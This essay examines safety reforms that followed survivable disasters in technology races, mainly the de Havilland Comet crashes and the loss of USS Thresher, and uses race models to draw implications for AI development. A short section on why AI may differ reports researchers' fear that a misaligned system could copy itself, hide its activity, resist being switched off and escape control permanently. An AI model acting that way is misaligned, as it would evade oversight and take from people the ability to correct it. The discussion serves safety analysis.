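# Safety reform after survivable disasters in technology races, and what it implies for AI

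## Learning from disasters in a technology race

A technology race is a competition in which firms or states try to reach a technical goal before a rival and are harmed by delay. The goal may be a new kind of airliner, a faster submarine or a landing on the Moon, and the harm may be a lost market, a military disadvantage or a loss of prestige. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the term more narrowly, for competitions in which the largest reward goes to the first company to develop a technology. The wider sense also includes navies and space agencies.

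In several such races, the best-known safety reforms came after fatal accidents. Britain changed how it tested pressurised aircraft after the crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1953 and 1954. The US Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety certification programme, in June 1963, two months after it lost USS *Thresher*. NASA redesigned the Apollo spacecraft after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. These are examples of reactive safety reform, meaning changes to design, testing, rules or organisation made in response to a disaster.

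*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, notes that cars, aircraft and food supply chains often face stricter outside scrutiny than AI does, and that in many cases this scrutiny began only after major disasters. If the companies racing to build more capable AI follow the same pattern, they will make their largest safety investments after their first serious failure. This would be a harmful way to learn, but it could work as long as people are still able to learn from the failure.

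There are reasons to doubt the pattern. Disasters produce inquiries, reports and named programmes, while few historians write about precautions that work, so a list of famous reforms will lean towards those that followed disasters. The statistical evidence is also mixed. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports Vinit Desai and Peter Madsen's finding that organisations launching rockets, satellites and shuttles learned more from failures than from successes and kept the knowledge for longer. But *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* ran the standard method of this literature on simulated data in which no learning took place, and still got strong, significant results. With an improved method and data on liver transplants, it found no direct evidence of learning from failure. According to Morgan,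 in *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Madsen himself recommends drawing lessons from smaller and cheaper mistakes, which does not support waiting for a large one.

### What a disaster can leave intact

A survivable disaster is one after which the programme, its institutions and the wider society can still investigate and change course, however many people died in it. Everyone aboard the *Thresher* died, but the disaster was survivable in this sense because the Navy, its shipyards and the American government were still there to correct the mistake.

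The definition bundles together three things that can come apart in practice.

To outlive a disaster, a programme needs money, permission to continue, and staff who understand the machine well enough to repair it. Passenger airships are the usual example of a technology that did not recover. They lost the public's confidence after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937 and never regained it. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, called a comparable moment for AI "very plausible" in The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026). The *Hindenburg* falls between the two categories used here, because the airship business could not recover but travellers could take an aeroplane instead.

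Learning from a disaster also depends on evidence of what went wrong, such as wreckage, recordings, test results and witnesses, and on investigators who are free to read and publish all of it. Deep water and official secrecy can both destroy evidence. Without it, a programme may survive the disaster but repair the wrong part.

The last requirement is a society able to act, with regulators, courts, legislatures, customers and a public that can demand a change. Such a society does not always act. Lutte and Bowen, of the University of Nebraska at Omaha, compared the activity of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before and after six airline disasters. Its rule-making, inspection and enforcement rose after crashes inside the United States and fell after crashes abroad. Six accidents are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that a regulator may respond as much to where a crash happened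 as to what it revealed about aircraft.

An unrecoverable failure leaves nobody able to correct the mistake. Human extinction and a permanent loss of control to AI systems would both be unrecoverable. The number of deaths does not by itself determine whether a failure is recoverable. A war or an epidemic could kill millions and leave governments able to reform, while a permanent loss of control might at first kill no one.

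### Why competitors put safety work off

Safety work costs time now. Every additional test or redesign moves the finishing date back, and everyone in the organisation can see the delay.

The benefit of a safety measure is an accident that does not happen, and people in the same organisation can disagree widely about how likely that accident was. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, recalls the estimates that came to light after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given mission at 1 in 100,000, and its engineers at about 1 in 100. The shuttle programme ended with two losses in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5. A manager who sincerely believes the first figure will see almost no safety benefit in a month's delay.

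The remaining difficulty is that a rival may not accept the same burden. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this problem. In a version with two teams, each has a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and knows neither its own capability nor its rival's. Each picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the higher score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its project succeeds instead of causing a disaster. A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. If each team also regards the other's success as no better than a disaster, losing is worth 0 too.

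Working through the model with these settings gives the following values.

| Safety of team A | Safety of team B | Chance that A finishes first | Value to A | Value to B | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 60% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

Both teams do well if both are fully careful. But team A can raise its expected value from 0.50 to 0.54 by cutting a tenth of its precautions, and team B then does better by cutting further than by staying careful. The cuts stop at a safety level of 0.5, where a team that moved to 0.4 or 0.6 would get about 0.24 instead of 0.25. Neither team is now any likelier to win than it was at the start, each has half the expected value, and the chance of disaster has gone from nothing to one in two. In the general formula the safety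 level at this resting point (a Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone) is

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here $n$ is the number of teams, $\mu$ is the range of capabilities, and $e$ is the "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to a rival's safe system. With $n = 2$, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$ the formula gives 0.5. If $e$ falls to 0.5, so that losing is only half as bad as a disaster, it gives 1 and the risk disappears. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would then get 0.74, against 0.75 for staying careful.

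The model has a single round, so no competitor in it can learn from a disaster. Adding a second round makes putting off safety work look even more attractive, provided the first disaster is survivable. Before an accident, a redesign means giving up a lead to fix a fault that may not exist. After an accident, the fleet is usually grounded anyway, so the redesign adds less delay, and its benefit is easier to see because investigators can often identify the part that failed. A competitor who waits for this reason is betting that the first disaster will be survivable.

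Economists have since modelled the AI race in more detail, and not all of them find that it must run at full speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each gain from arriving early but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. In the baseline, they pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research effort, the same stretch takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from someone else's scenario, so the result illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. The more robust finding is that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

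*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and share the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, the firms may end up either racing or holding back. When the risk is high enough, only holding back is stable, even if no government requires it. Fear of a shared catastrophe can therefore restrain competitors who care only about profit, provided they actually feel that fear. People can disagree widely about how large a risk is, as two groups within NASA did in their estimates for the shuttle.

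The experimental evidence is thinner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 online participants as rival companies. In each round, players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Two Safe players earned 1 each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each; when the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe also moved players faster towards a final prize but increased their chance of losing everything if they won. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but raising it from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. A later exploratory analysis found that players chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more often, but this effect was statistically significant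 in only some versions of the analysis. A short game with private risks is weak evidence about companies or navies, but the results fit the logic of the table, in which a cut by one team gives the other a reason to follow.

### Why AI may be different

Modern AI systems, such as chatbots and "agents" that carry out long tasks on a computer, run on large models that developers train on enormous amounts of data instead of programming rule by rule. Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Training shapes how a model behaves but does not give the developer a readable list of its aims. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and nobody yet has a method known to work on systems much more capable than today's. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable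 misaligned system could copy itself, hide what it was doing and resist attempts to switch it off. Gan's model includes this danger, which grows with capability because stronger systems are likelier to have unintended aims and harder to contain. If such a system escaped permanently, there might be no inquiry and no improved second version, because the people who would have ordered them would no longer be in charge. Other researchers doubt that such a failure would happen without smaller ones first.

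On the pessimistic view, the benefits and drawbacks of safety work can't be weighed in the usual way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the downside of safety testing in normal research is a delay, or at worst a lost investment and some damage to reputation. In a race to build AI that matches people at everything, the same testing may help determine whether the result is a valuable product or ruin for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also leave less time and fewer resources for alignment research.

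Even so, some people in the industry seem to be counting on a survivable disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that the head of one leading AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. The remark is weak evidence because it is second-hand and anonymous. But the view it describes relies on a disaster to bring about reform, and assumes that the first one will be about the size of the 1986 Soviet reactor explosion, which was terrible but survivable in the sense used here.

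### Five questions for every case

To judge whether the historical cases support this hope, we need to know more than the fact that reform followed disaster. Five questions help identify the relevant details.

1. **What did people know beforehand?** A disaster may expose a danger that nobody had understood, or it may finally win a hearing for people who had been warning about it for years. *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents* takes a similar distinction from the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who calls such accidents "focusing events". If the warnings existed, the disaster supplied attention more than knowledge, and something cheaper might have done the same. Scientific American's *Whistleblowers Make Spaceflight Safer, Says Witness to Apollo Tragedy* reports that many warnings about the Apollo capsule came to light only after the fire.

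2. **What did the race have to do with it?** Haste is easy to blame and hard to prove. By 1986 the contest with the Soviet Union had largely faded, yet NASA was still pressing to keep up the shuttle's launch rate, in order to justify what the programme had cost. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe a further cause that needs no rival at all: each flight that survives a known fault makes the fault look more acceptable, until the people urging caution have to prove that the next flight is unsafe.

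3. **What did the programme change?** A redesigned part, a new test, an independent inspector and a new habit of mind are different reforms, and some last longer than others. NASA redesigned the shuttle's boosters after *Challenger*, but according to *Reflections on safety* its safety culture remained flawed, and it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003.

4. **What did the change cost in time and money?** The case for putting safety off rests on the claim that it would lose the race. If a programme stopped for a year or more after a disaster and still won, the claim was weaker than it had sounded beforehand. If the pause handed the market to a rival, the people who had resisted delay had a point, though an earlier and shorter delay might have cost less.

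5. **What made recovery possible?** The answer may be a wreck that divers could reach, a government willing to go on paying, a spare vehicle, or a rival that was itself in trouble. Each of these is a condition that an AI failure might or might not meet.

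## The de Havilland Comet crashes of 1953 and 1954

The British firm de Havilland spent the Second World War building military aircraft. When it returned to civil work, its designers chose to build a jet airliner instead of another propeller one. The firm had experience with jet fighters and a subsidiary that made jet engines, and the designers thought a jet airliner would put it ahead of its competitors. Design work on the Comet began in September 1946. In January 1947 British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state airline, and the Ministry of Supply agreed to buy the aircraft without waiting for a prototype, which let de Havilland prepare for production while it was still designing the plane.

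The first Comet flew on 27 July 1949. A competitor, the Avro Jetliner, first flew only two weeks later, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, but never reached production. A Comet began the world's first scheduled jet passenger service on 2 May 1952.

To carry a paying load far enough, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day, and its structure had to be as light as possible. People cannot breathe comfortably at that height, so the aircraft kept its cabin pressure about 8.25 pounds per square inch above that of the outside air, a difference roughly 50 percent greater than usual. The light metal fuselage therefore expanded and contracted on every flight.

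### Testing beyond the rules

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), signed by Lord Cohen and three technical assessors, is the fullest record of what de Havilland did to make that shell safe. It describes testing that went beyond the rules. British and international rules required a proof test at 1.33 times the working pressure (the pressure difference in normal flight), after which the cabin must show no permanent change of shape. De Havilland tested to twice the working pressure. It built two cabin sections for the tests, each about 25 feet long. It loaded the front one some 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, and a further 2,000 times to slightly more than the working pressure.

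The firm went so far because windows, doors and hatches had failed on earlier aircraft, and it wanted a bigger margin against such failures. It also believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure would never fail from the smaller, repeated load of ordinary flights. The Air Registration Board, which set the British requirements and advised the minister on certificates, believed this too.

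They were wrong because of metal fatigue, the weakening of metal by repeated loads. A part that can hold a heavy steady load can still break under a lighter one applied thousands of times, as small cracks form and grow. The metal survives fewer repetitions the closer the stress is to the level that would break it at once. Engineers had studied fatigue for about a century, and around 1950 they began testing the wings of transport aircraft for it after several wings had failed early. But the court found that designers had not realised until the middle of 1952 that pressure cabins needed fatigue testing too.

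Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, learned of the problem through a committee on military transports. In June 1953, when the Comet had been carrying passengers for more than a year, the Air Registration Board proposed a civil test of 15,000 repeated loadings. That summer, de Havilland put its front test section, which had already been through 2,000 pressurisations, through about 16,000 more at roughly the working pressure. The skin failed from fatigue at the corner of a window after about 18,000 in total. No Comet in service had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the firm wanted the aircraft to last for 10,000, so the margin looked ample.

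The crashes are hard to blame on haste. Competition pushed de Havilland to build lighter and fly higher than anyone had before, but nobody at the inquiry suggested that the firm had knowingly taken unnecessary risks.

### Why the fatigue test gave a false answer

When a stretched sheet of metal has a hole in it, the metal beside the hole has to carry the load that the missing piece would have carried. This effect, called stress concentration, is greatest at tight corners. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the corners of the cabin windows, less than half of the roughly 65,000 that would break the alloy. But the 28,000 figure was an average over two or three inches of skin, and investigators later estimated the stress at the very edge at about 43,000.

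De Havilland had a good reason to distrust the higher figure. If the stress was 43,000 at the working pressure, it should have been 86,000 at twice that pressure. That stress would have broken the alloy, but the test section had survived the doubled pressure.

Metal is elastic up to a certain stress, meaning it returns to its old size when the load comes off, but above that stress it stretches permanently. At twice the working pressure, the corners of the openings stretched permanently while most of the skin stayed elastic. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched corners. In later cycles the load had to undo that squeeze before it could pull the corners apart, so the peak stress there was lower than in a new cabin. This permanent stretching, called cold-working, made the test section more resistant to fatigue than any Comet that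 carried passengers.

| Cabin | Highest pressure applied, as a multiple of working pressure | Pressurisations before failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front test section | 2 | about 18,000 |
| G-ALYU, later tested at Farnborough | 1.33 | 3,060 |
| G-ALYP, lost off Elba | 1.33 | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY, lost off Naples | 1.33 | 900 |

The FAA calls the reuse of the overloaded section the significant misstep. Cohen's court more cautiously called the overload at least a partial explanation. The test sections also differed from a real cabin because stiff bulkheads closed their open ends. The windows in the front section sat close to one of these bulkheads, which may have changed the stress around the windows.

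Harper told the court that he had known earlier overloading might lengthen a specimen's life. He had judged that the number of test cycles exceeded the number of flights by enough to allow for any such effect. The court thought this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. The danger was therefore partly suspected, but it was not a well-known one that managers had ignored. Testing a second front section that had not been overloaded might have exposed it in 1953.

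### Calcutta, Elba and the return to service

On 2 May 1953, a year to the day after the first passenger service, a BOAC Comet broke up in a violent storm six minutes after leaving Calcutta. All 43 people aboard died. An Indian court reported within the month that the storm's gusts, or the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft in them, had overstressed the airframe. It recommended a closer study of the wreckage to find which part had failed first. Cohen's court later saw no good reason to doubt the Indian finding, and the storm is still the official cause. Some accounts, including the FAA's in places, count three fatigue crashes, but the evidence does not show that fatigue caused this one.

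The second break-up came on 10 January 1954. Comet G-ALYP had left Rome for London and was climbing through about 27,000 feet when its crew's radio message to another BOAC aircraft stopped mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC suspended its Comet services at once, although the minister did not withdraw the aircraft's certificate. The next day the airline called a meeting, which set up a committee under Charles Abell, BOAC's deputy operations director for engineering. The committee included members from de Havilland and the Air Registration Board.

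The committee considered six possible causes:

- vibration of the control surfaces
- structural failure in strong gusts
- faults in the flying controls
- fatigue, mainly in the wing
- sudden loss of cabin pressure, mainly through a defective window panel
- fire around the engines

The investigators thought fire was the most likely cause. They also had good reason to worry about the wing, because cracks had just appeared in a prototype's wing under test, after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours. Gusts load a wing many times in a flight, while the cabin goes through one large change of pressure. De Havilland's test of 18,000 pressure cycles also seemed to have ruled out the cabin. That test was misleading, and because of it first the manufacturer and then the investigators discounted the cabin, which was the part that had failed.

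The committee's modifications were thorough enough to include steel plating around the engines to catch a broken turbine blade, although no blade had ever failed in an engine of that type. None of the modifications dealt with metal fatigue in the cabin.

The minister let the Comet return to service after hearing from BOAC and two safety bodies. Abell sent his report to BOAC's operations director on 17 February. Two days later the airline's chairman forwarded it to the minister, and wrote that, unless new evidence emerged, BOAC would have taken every possible step once the work was complete. Lord Brabazon, chairman of the Air Registration Board, conceded that nobody had found a definite cause, but said that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". His board saw no reason to keep the modified Comets grounded once they had passed their flight tests. The Air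 Safety Board, a separate advisory body, gave the minister similar advice on 5 March. It could not rule out a common cause for the Elba and Calcutta crashes, but recommended a return to normal service without special restrictions. The minister agreed, and Comets carried passengers again from 23 March.

These bodies were not fully independent of one another. Brabazon sat on both boards. Airlines, manufacturers and insurers held 12 of the 18 seats on the Air Registration Board. BOAC and de Havilland had both helped choose the modifications that the boards were judging. The court still blamed nobody. It heard that no country routinely grounded every aircraft of a type after one unexplained accident, and it found that the minister had received proper advice.

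The advisers lacked evidence. By 23 March the Royal Navy had raised the engines, the centre of the wing and some of the rear fuselage, but the front fuselage and the piece of cabin where the break had started were still on the seabed. Nobody then expected the Navy to recover nearly as much as it eventually did. Because nobody had found the cause, the Comets returned to service with better fire protection and reinforced wings, but with a cabin as weak as before.

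On 8 April, 16 days after flights resumed, Comet G-ALYY broke up near Naples on its way from Rome to Cairo, killing all 21 people aboard. South African Airways was operating it under charter. The break-up happened at about the same height and about as long after take-off as the Elba aircraft's. G-ALYY had gone through the special checks and modifications, and on 15 February it had passed a proof test at 1.33 times the working pressure. The Elba aircraft had passed the same test two months before it was lost. The test could show that a cabin was strong enough at the time, but not how many more flights it would last.

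BOAC stopped flying its Comets again, and this time the government withdrew the certificate.

### The water tank at Farnborough

The Minister of Supply told Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, to investigate using all of the establishment's resources. Hall had been one of the five members of the Air Safety Board when it recommended resuming flights. On 18 April he decided to test a whole Comet cabin under repeated loading. He had no proof that the cabin was at fault, but the two accidents looked alike. The modifications made after Elba had not prevented the second accident, which killed 21 people, and this seemed to rule out many of the other explanations.

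His engineers used G-ALYU, a Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights. They placed the cabin in a large tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise its pressure. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a failing cabin would split without flying apart, and they could study the break, repair it and continue. A cabin bursting under compressed air would have released as much energy as a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence of where the failure began. The water outside also supported the weight of the water inside. In each simulated flight the engineers raised and lowered the cabin pressure and flexed the wings to imitate gusts. About every 1,000 simulated flights they also applied a proof load of 1.33 times the working pressure.

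The cabin split from the corner of an escape-hatch window after 1,830 simulated flights, which brought its total to 3,060. It split during a proof load, but algae from the tank had already stained part of the crack, which must therefore have been open for several cycles. The establishment's head of structures thought this total might equal about 2,500 flights in service, since the test left out engine vibration and the jolts of take-off and landing.

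That was still far more than the 1,290 flights of the Elba aircraft or the 900 of the Naples one. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was therefore not fully persuaded. If the average life was about 3,000 flights, he thought it improbable that two aircraft had failed at around 1,000. The investigators answered that the lives of supposedly identical structures vary a great deal. Under high stress, they expected the longest life to be at least nine times the shortest, and among the three Comets it was only 3.4 times. Tye could not name another cause they had missed, but he was right that the tank test alone proved only that fatigue was possible.

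Pieces of the cabin had left paint and scratches on the recovered wings, which meant that the wings were still whole when the cabin burst. The investigators then reasoned that the first fragments to blow off should lie further back along the flight path, towards Rome. In August an Italian fishing boat trawling that area brought up a piece of the cabin roof that showed signs of metal fatigue.

This piece of roof held two cut-outs for the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation aid. The court concluded that the break had probably begun at a bolt hole near the right rear corner of the rear cut-out. This contradicts the popular story that the Comets crashed because their square passenger windows burst. In the tank, the failure began at an escape hatch. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that nobody knows where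 the Naples aircraft failed. Corners mattered because they concentrated the stress, but smaller details mattered too. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016) note in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* that the recess cut for the bolt's head left a knife-edge of metal around the hole.

Investigators were lucky that the Elba wreckage lay only 420 to 600 feet down, and by the end of August the Navy had raised about 70 percent of the aircraft by weight. The Naples wreckage lay under more than 3,000 feet of water and could not be recovered, and the court said only that a common cause was "at least possible". If both aircraft had fallen into deep water, the tank result would have been almost the only evidence of what caused the crashes.

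The decisive test was also quick. Aerossurance dates the failure in the tank to 24 June at the latest, less than ten weeks after Hall's decision. The pause between the Elba crash and the return to service had lasted slightly more than ten weeks, so there had been time for a whole-cabin test before the Naples crash. Hall did have advantages that Abell's committee lacked, including a second accident to compare and the full resources of a state laboratory.

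### What the industry changed

The main British reform addressed the fault in de Havilland's testing. During the inquiry the Air Registration Board announced that it would want at least two airframes of a new prototype, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. From 1 July 1956, according to the FAA, the British rules required a repeated-loading test on a complete pressure cabin that had not been used for earlier strength tests. De Havilland promised thicker skin, redesigned openings and stricter repair of cracks. The court also recommended measuring the stress across a cabin much more widely with strain gauges, small sensors that record how far metal stretches.

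The court of inquiry left the inspection system mostly unchanged. Some people at the inquiry wanted inspectors to work for the Air Registration Board instead of the manufacturers. The court rejected this because it thought the company building an aircraft had to stay responsible for the aircraft's quality.

The crashes also contributed to a broader change in what designers assumed about when parts would fail. The Comet followed the safe-life approach, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and repair or replace it before then. This approach depends on an accurate estimate, and the Comet's was badly wrong. Fail-safe design assumes that a crack may appear early. It gives the load another path around a broken part and keeps the structure strong enough to hold until inspectors find the damage. The Comet's cabin had no straps at its weakest points to stop a running crack. Wanhill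 and colleagues date the move to fail-safe design to the late 1950s and attribute it to the Comet "and other experiences".

The two American jets that followed, the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8, had fail-safe features. Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish (2010), in *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety, Including a Compendium of Selected Structural Accidents*, list tests of both aircraft, including one in which Douglas drove a wedge into a DC-8 fuselage. Cosgrove, in *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, attributes these features to the lessons of the Comet. It is not established how much of this Boeing had designed before the crashes, so the 707's whole structure should not be credited to them. Boeing could have learned from the crashes, because de Havilland published its findings and discussed them with foreign organisations.

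Not everyone who needed this lesson learned it. The US Air Force had accepted Boeing's B-47 bomber based on static tests, which apply a load without repeating it. In March and April 1958, the Air Force lost four B-47s to fatigue, two on the same day, and had to inspect and repair more than 1,600 aircraft. Early fail-safe rules for airliners did not require a full-scale fatigue test either, although such a test had exposed the Comet's weakness.

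### What de Havilland lost

The Comet was out of passenger service for four years. It returned as the larger, stronger Comet 4 and opened the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958. The Boeing 707 followed on 26 October. Cosgrove puts the Comet's original lead at five years, and on this route it had shrunk to 22 days. De Havilland built 77 Comet 4s, while the 707 and the DC-8 took most of the market. In Cosgrove's view, the British aircraft industry never recovered.

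The crashes may not explain all of that. The early Comet carried only 44 passengers for 2,500 miles, and a bigger American jet might have overtaken it anyway. But de Havilland probably did lose the race because it stopped for safety. The delay was long partly because it came so late. In 1953 de Havilland could have tested a fresh cabin section while its aircraft kept flying, but by the summer of 1954 it had to redesign a grounded fleet and win back a frightened public.

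Its rivals could study the results without having lost an aircraft. This gives competitors another reason to put off safety work, because they can learn from the first company to fail without bearing its losses.

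## The loss of USS Thresher in 1963

USS *Thresher* was the first of a new class of American nuclear submarines built to hunt Soviet ones. The US Navy had learned from its first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, how hard such a boat was to catch. By the autumn of 1957, the *Nautilus* had faced 5,000 mock attacks in exercises. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, those attacks would have sunk an older submarine 300 times, but they "sank" the *Nautilus* only three times. The Navy feared that the Soviet Union would soon copy the technology, and it wanted a boat that could find and destroy the copies. The *Thresher* entered service in August 1961 with the most powerful sonar of its day, quieter machinery and a much greater diving depth.

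The submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep dive about 220 miles off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. It had just spent nine months under repair at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in New England, which had built it.

### Nearly twice as deep

A submarine's test depth is the greatest depth at which the Navy lets it operate. The Navy still censors the test depth of the *Thresher*, but the usual published figure is 1,300 feet, compared with 700 for other American submarines designed after the Second World War. A team of volunteer researchers writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (2023) argues that the overarching cause of the disaster was a failure to appreciate how dangerous this increase in depth was.

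Depth makes a leak worse in two ways. Water comes in faster because the pressure outside is higher, and the crew has more trouble getting it out. In an emergency a submarine rises by blowing compressed air into its ballast tanks to push out the water, and the air has to work against the same outside pressure. The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) gives these rates for the *Thresher*, in tons of water a minute:

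| Depth | In through a 2-inch hole | In through a 4-inch hole | Out by blowing the tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 feet | 6.0 | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| 700 feet | 7.9 | 31.7 | 12.4 |
| 1,300 feet | about 10.8 | about 43 | withheld |

The inflows in the last row are calculated from the rule that flow through a hole rises with the square root of the depth.

Much of the boat's equipment had not improved as much as her hull. The design rule for the air system required enough air to blow the tanks twice at periscope depth, regardless of how deep the boat was meant to go, and the *Thresher* carried about as much air as the previous class, which could not dive as deep. According to an earlier article for the U.S. Naval Institute, crews had tested such systems only in shallow water, for a few seconds at a time. The electrical switchboards were protected against drips but not against spray from below. The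 firm that wrote her technical manual copied large parts of it from the manual for an older class with different systems.

Thresher's first captain, Dean Axene, called her the best anti-submarine submarine afloat, but wrote in November 1962 that the most dangerous condition aboard was salt-water flooding at or near test depth.

The people who should have updated the rules were overstretched. In the four years before the loss, the Navy's annual shipbuilding programme grew from about $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion, while the ceiling on civilian staff at the Bureau of Ships, which designed and bought the Navy's vessels, fell from 3,800 to 3,100. The number of specialist engineering officers also fell, from 1,057 to about 840. The Navy's court of inquiry attributed the faults it found to rapid technical change and the "accelerated pace of the submarine program". This is stronger evidence that a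 race weakened safety than anything in the Comet inquiry.

### What the shipyard knew

Many of the *Thresher*'s pipes had silver-brazed joints, in which molten silver alloy flows into the gap between two pieces and seals it. About 3,000 of these joints, each at least two inches wide, were in systems where a failure would be dangerous.

Such joints had already failed at sea. In November 1960 a five-inch joint failed in the diesel submarine USS *Barbel* at about 650 feet and nearly sank it. Another failed in USS *Skate* at 600 feet, under the polar ice. Some of the joints that failed had passed pressure tests. By 1962 inspectors had a better method, ultrasonic testing, which uses sound to measure how much of a joint has bonded. The Navy's standard required only 40 percent of the joint to be bonded.

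In August 1962 the Bureau of Ships told the shipyard to keep at least one ultrasonic testing team at work throughout the *Thresher*'s overhaul and to examine as many joints as possible. The yard had put this inspection on a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning it must not hold up the boat. The team would start with uninsulated joints, and workers would strip the insulation from others only if time allowed. By 29 November the team had tested 145 of the old joints and rejected 20 (13.8 percent). On 4 December the yard's managers decided not to strip any more insulation, and the testing stopped. The *Thresher*'s captain received a copy of the decision, but nobody told the Bureau.

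In his testimony to Congress, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) extends the result to the whole boat and estimates that more than 400 joints were substandard (13.8 percent of 3,000 is 414). The estimate is rough because the team tested the joints it could easily reach, and even a random sample of 145 would be consistent with about 250 to 600 substandard joints. A substandard joint also wasn't necessarily about to break. Earlier in 1962 the Bureau had accepted six of them in the *Thresher*'s hydraulic pipes, and all six survived tests in which the Navy set off 10,000-pound explosive charges near the boat.

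Senior officers were confident that the original joints were sound because they had survived more than 40 dives to test depth, the explosions and a pressure test. De Havilland had trusted the Comet's cabin for a similar reason.

The schedule mattered too. Vice Admiral Bernard Austin, the president of the court, told Congress that the yard had been trying to meet a deadline, and that more testing would have delayed the boat and raised the cost. The overhaul was due to end on 18 January, but its completion was postponed five times, to April, and the work took more than 100,000 man-days instead of the planned 35,000. The yard had the boat for another four months after it stopped testing.

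One team had needed at least three months to test 145 joints, and at that pace the rest would have taken about five years. But the yard could have tested more joints than it did, and it could easily have reported the results to the Bureau. Unlike the weakness in the Comet's cabin, this danger was known, and people who knew about it chose to stop testing.

### The last nine minutes

The Navy's account of the sinking begins at about 9:09 in the morning, with the boat at test depth.

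1. **Leak.** A pipe or joint failed in the engine room and let in water through a hole between two and five inches wide. The court's preferred computer simulation put it at slightly more than four.
2. **Electrical failure.** Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment. At 9:11 the main pumps that circulated water through the reactor stopped, or at least left their fast setting.
3. **Reactor shutdown.** The reactor shut itself down automatically. The standard procedure then cut off steam to the engines, although the hot reactor could still have driven the boat for a few minutes. The Navy had approved a way of using that heat for another submarine, but not for the *Thresher*. Her battery-powered motor could manage only about five knots.
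4. **Ice in the air system.** The crew tried to blow the ballast tanks. Compressed air cools as it expands, and moisture in it froze on small strainers that protected the valves from dirt. The ice blocked the flow.

At 9:13 the crew told their escort ship, USS *Skylark*, that they were having "minor difficulties" and trying to blow the ballast tanks. A second blow lasted about half a minute. The hull collapsed at 9:18.

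Ice formation is the best-supported step in the explanation of the sinking. The court ordered a long blow of the ballast tanks on USS *Tinosa*, a sister boat still under construction, and ice blocked and ruptured the strainers in about 30 seconds.

### A cause still in dispute

In June 1963 the court reported an explanation that it called probable, and warned that conjecture might be mistaken for fact. The volunteer researchers point out that nobody photographed the crushed hull until 1964.

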